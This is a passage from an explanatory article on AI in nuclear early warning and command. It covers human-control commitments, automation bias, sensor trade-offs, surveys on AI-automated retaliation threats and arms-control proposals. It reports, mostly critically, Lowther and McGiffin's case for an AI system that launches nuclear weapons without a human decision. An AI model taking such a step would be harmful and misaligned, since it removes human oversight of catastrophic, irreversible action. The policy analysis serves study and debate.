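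Even the broader wording was not meant to keep AI out of warning systems. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that he suggested a commitment on AI and nuclear decisions while at the White House in 2021, and that Defense Department staff found the idea strange. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and thinks the restriction should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

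US law does not go much further. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Those safeguards include confirming that an order is genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. The drafters also saw opportunities for AI in strategic communications and in modeling how weapons work, according to the law firm K&L Gates's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The section's title, as listed in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, includes the phrase "sense of Congress," which usually marks an opinion rather than an enforceable rule. Two launch officers who turned their keys on an authentic order would meet the requirement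 for human action even if the order was based on a false warning.

In Lin's extreme example of the same gap, an AI processes all the satellite and radar data with no people involved and sends the president a high-confidence recommendation. A human is in the loop because the president decides, but the president knows only what the AI has reported, and people tend to defer to computers.

A promise of human control does even less to prevent errors of omission. If software discarded the track of a real missile as noise, operators might have no decision to make. None of these commitments requires a military to measure how often people catch a machine's errors, or sets a minimum rate.

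### The case for automating more of the warning

Horowitz and colleagues hope that automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to consider an ambiguous warning. Computers could sort growing amounts of sensor data, help operators recognize false signals, and get orders through despite jamming. But shortening the process also removes steps at which someone might stop a mistake.

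They also wrote that human-machine teaming "could help offset automation bias" and so allow more autonomous systems, though they called many of the expected benefits speculative. They expected most states to avoid automating warning or command much further, because the Petrov incident had shown the danger. They allowed for two main exceptions. A state might automate further where closer teaming could reduce false alarms, or because it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

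Faster processing can help a warning team catch errors if the team gets to spend the saved time checking. Suppose a team has three minutes and spends one gathering data and two checking the alert. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, as in the earlier example, the team will find one about 33 percent of the time. If software gathered the data instantly and the team checked for all three minutes, that would rise to 45 percent. If commanders instead asked for the report a minute sooner, it would stay at 33 percent. Kimball worries that militaries will use the speed to operate faster, at the expense of human oversight.

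Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, and Scharre debated the issue in January 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Mineiro argued that every minute computers save in classifying a missile and plotting its path gives people another minute for judgment. Scharre replied that AI learns from data and nobody has data on nuclear war. A system might work well for years in peacetime, so that people come to trust it, and then fail in its first real crisis.

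Scharre's objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Warning crews have watched hundreds of conventional missiles, so software can learn what a launch looks like, but not what comes before a surprise nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one bracing to be attacked.

In the earlier formula, better software could reduce f, the chance of a false alarm, but it would not supply p, the chance of an attack before any alert. If it cut false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, an alert on a quiet day would have about a 9 percent chance of being real, compared with 1 percent before. Most alerts would still be false, and the crew would have had much less practice at dismissing them.

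Horowitz and colleagues suggest a simple change to the display. The Soviet system flashed "launch" and "missile strike" at Petrov when its satellites had detected only a flash of light. Displaying "flash" instead would have left the interpretation to him, though it would have added a step. The change follows the same idea as the transparent displays that seemed to help reactor crews at Halden, and it requires no artificial intelligence.

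### Sorting safer uses from riskier ones

Lin thinks the argument over AI in nuclear systems is too general, because the term covers everything from a word processor's auto-complete to advice on whether to fire. Lin would judge each use separately and consider it less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
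- someone can check the output against known facts;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- an independent safeguard can prevent the worst consequences of a failure.

Predicting when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions. There is time to review targets chosen in advance, but not those chosen during an attack. Lin is wary of AI that recommends courses of action because its recommendations depend on judgments, such as what an enemy intends, that nobody can check against a known answer.

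The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, is less concerned about such advice. Its *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates decision support as relatively low risk and probably stabilizing, though it calls for more research and advises against automated retaliation. The disagreement may partly be over definitions, since "decision support" could mean calculating a flight path or proposing a nuclear strike.

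Lin's list is useful because people can apply it before a system has any operating record. Two of its conditions, time to review and a known answer to compare against, bear directly on automation bias. Lin suggests that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but counting them could mislead. A program that classifies missile tracks might meet four of the six and fail on consequences and time, the two that matter most to a warning crew. Lin accepts that the conditions have no common scale, so policymakers would still have to decide which ones every system must meet.

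### False confidence from combined data

Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. A small error in an image-recognition program or a chatbot's summary could pass from one system to another until it reached people who did not know AI had been involved. If press accounts are right, the false 2026 report about a Chinese ship's cargo followed much the same path.

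By the earlier figures, a single alert has about a 1 percent chance of being real on a quiet day but about a 91 percent chance in a severe crisis. If faulty AI analysis convinced officers that a severe crisis had begun, they could treat a false alert as almost certainly real, even though nobody had altered the warning system.

The Soviet Union had a similar problem without modern AI. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB built to compare Soviet and American strength and indicate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted what the leaders already believed, so its results reinforced their fears, which were already high in 1983. Many of those leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust numerical results, though the program was only one influence among several.

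Lin argues that an AI combining data from all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because the simulation was designed to look real. But that depends on where the AI got its data. The radar sites reported no attack that night, so a program that received their reports directly might have noticed the conflict, while one that saw only the output of NORAD's computer could not have.

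Shanahan wants US leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants militaries to study how AI in conventional systems might affect nuclear decisions. Disclosure takes little effort and would help officers recognize when several reports came from one source, but it would not show whether the reports were right. Shanahan also concedes that there may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

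### Always and never

Sagan described the "always/never dilemma," the conflict between always being ready to launch and never launching by mistake. More automation does not remove it. Suppose a country has two independent sensors, each of which detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The country still has to decide whether an alarm from one sensor counts as a warning or whether both must agree.

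| What counts as a warning | Attacks missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 2 days in 10,000 |
| Both sensors report an attack | 2 in 100 | 1 day in 100 million |

Requiring both sensors nearly eliminates false warnings, but the country would miss 200 times as many attacks. Better sensors or better-trained crews would improve both rows, but the government would still have to choose between them.

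Horowitz and colleagues expect the choice to depend on how secure a country's arsenal is. A country whose submarines could retaliate after any attack could wait for the second sensor, because missing a warning would be less disastrous. One that feared losing its whole arsenal in a first strike would have reason to act on either sensor and to automate its response. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in AI partly for this reason. A regime that feared a coup might also automate so that it could entrust its weapons to fewer people.

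Neither a frightened country nor a secure one has to consider teaming when deciding whether to automate. The frightened country might automate even if its crews accepted whatever the machine reported, because stopping to question it would take time. The secure country would gain little from further automation, however good its crews were at catching errors. Perimeter fits this account, though it is only one case.

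AI could increase the pressure without being part of any command system. Lin and Shanahan both warn that AI might help a country find its enemy's missile submarines. The enemy could then no longer count on retaliating, and Lin thinks the country that found them might be more likely to attempt a disarming first strike. Lin adds that a country's choice of weapons matters as much as its software. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so their owner may want to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Without silo missiles, a false warning would be less dangerous, whether or not the crew believed it.

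### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the most explicit case for automated retaliation in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an attack might destroy the American command system before a president could order retaliation. They concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (summarized in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of *Delegating Destruction*). They have since repeated the argument, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026).

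Lowther and McGiffin have identified a real problem, since a president already has less than ten minutes to decide, but most researchers reject their solution. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who favor AI in many parts of nuclear deterrence, insist that accountable people decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the 2010 "flash crash," when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, which a city hit by a nuclear weapon would not. Lin wrote that nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, which is hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's article.

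The United States also needs such a system less than Soviet leaders thought their country did. American submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they could still retaliate after an enemy destroyed Washington if someone could get an order to them. That is an argument for sturdier communications and clear rules on who takes command if the president dies, neither of which requires a machine to judge whether an attack has happened.

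### Threats that nobody can call off

A country may also want automation to make its threats more believable. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. An automatic launch system might work the same way, since fear of destruction would not stop it from retaliating.

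Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the people who might face such a threat. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that Russia has switched it on.

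They surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023 and about 1,060 more in 2024, and each person read one of the two versions. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the other one.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
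| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result is some evidence that automated threats could work on politicians, but with 117 participants, a nine-point difference is about ten people, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

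A real threat would also be harder to believe than the one in the survey, which told participants that the system was on. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that nobody can easily show an enemy what a piece of software will do. If a country automated its launch system and could not prove it, its leaders would lose the ability to back down, and the enemy would not know that they had. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders may also dislike giving up personal control, and they don't recommend that any country automate its launch system.

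Human-machine teaming would be a disadvantage for a country with this motive. The threat depends on the belief that nobody will stop the machine, so a well-trained officer with good displays and the authority to cancel a launch would weaken the threat.

### Proposals for limits

In 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ensuring that command systems with AI stay under human control and never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. Arms-control advocates want firmer rules. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed several in July 2026:

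- a commitment, preferably binding, to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons;
- a physical separation between AI that assists early warning and the systems that can launch;
- no AI in choosing nuclear targets;
- regular reports to an international expert group on how each country uses AI in nuclear command;
- an end to plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation.

Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) added a proposal for independent audits and urged Presidents Trump and Xi to begin talks on the subject at their summit that month. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

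Lin doubts that countries will agree to limits they cannot verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined country could disguise that code. Lin therefore has more confidence in limits that each country sets on itself. Many of Kimball's proposals would be worth adopting unilaterally, because a state that separates its warning software from its launch systems protects itself from its own errors even if its rivals do not.

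That separation would stop a machine from launching by itself, but it would do little about automation bias. A warning officer who believed a false alert would report it, and a president who believed the officer could order a launch. Ending plans for prompt retaliation would do more, because leaders could wait for radar data or for the first reported explosion. But a country afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike would find this proposal the hardest to accept.
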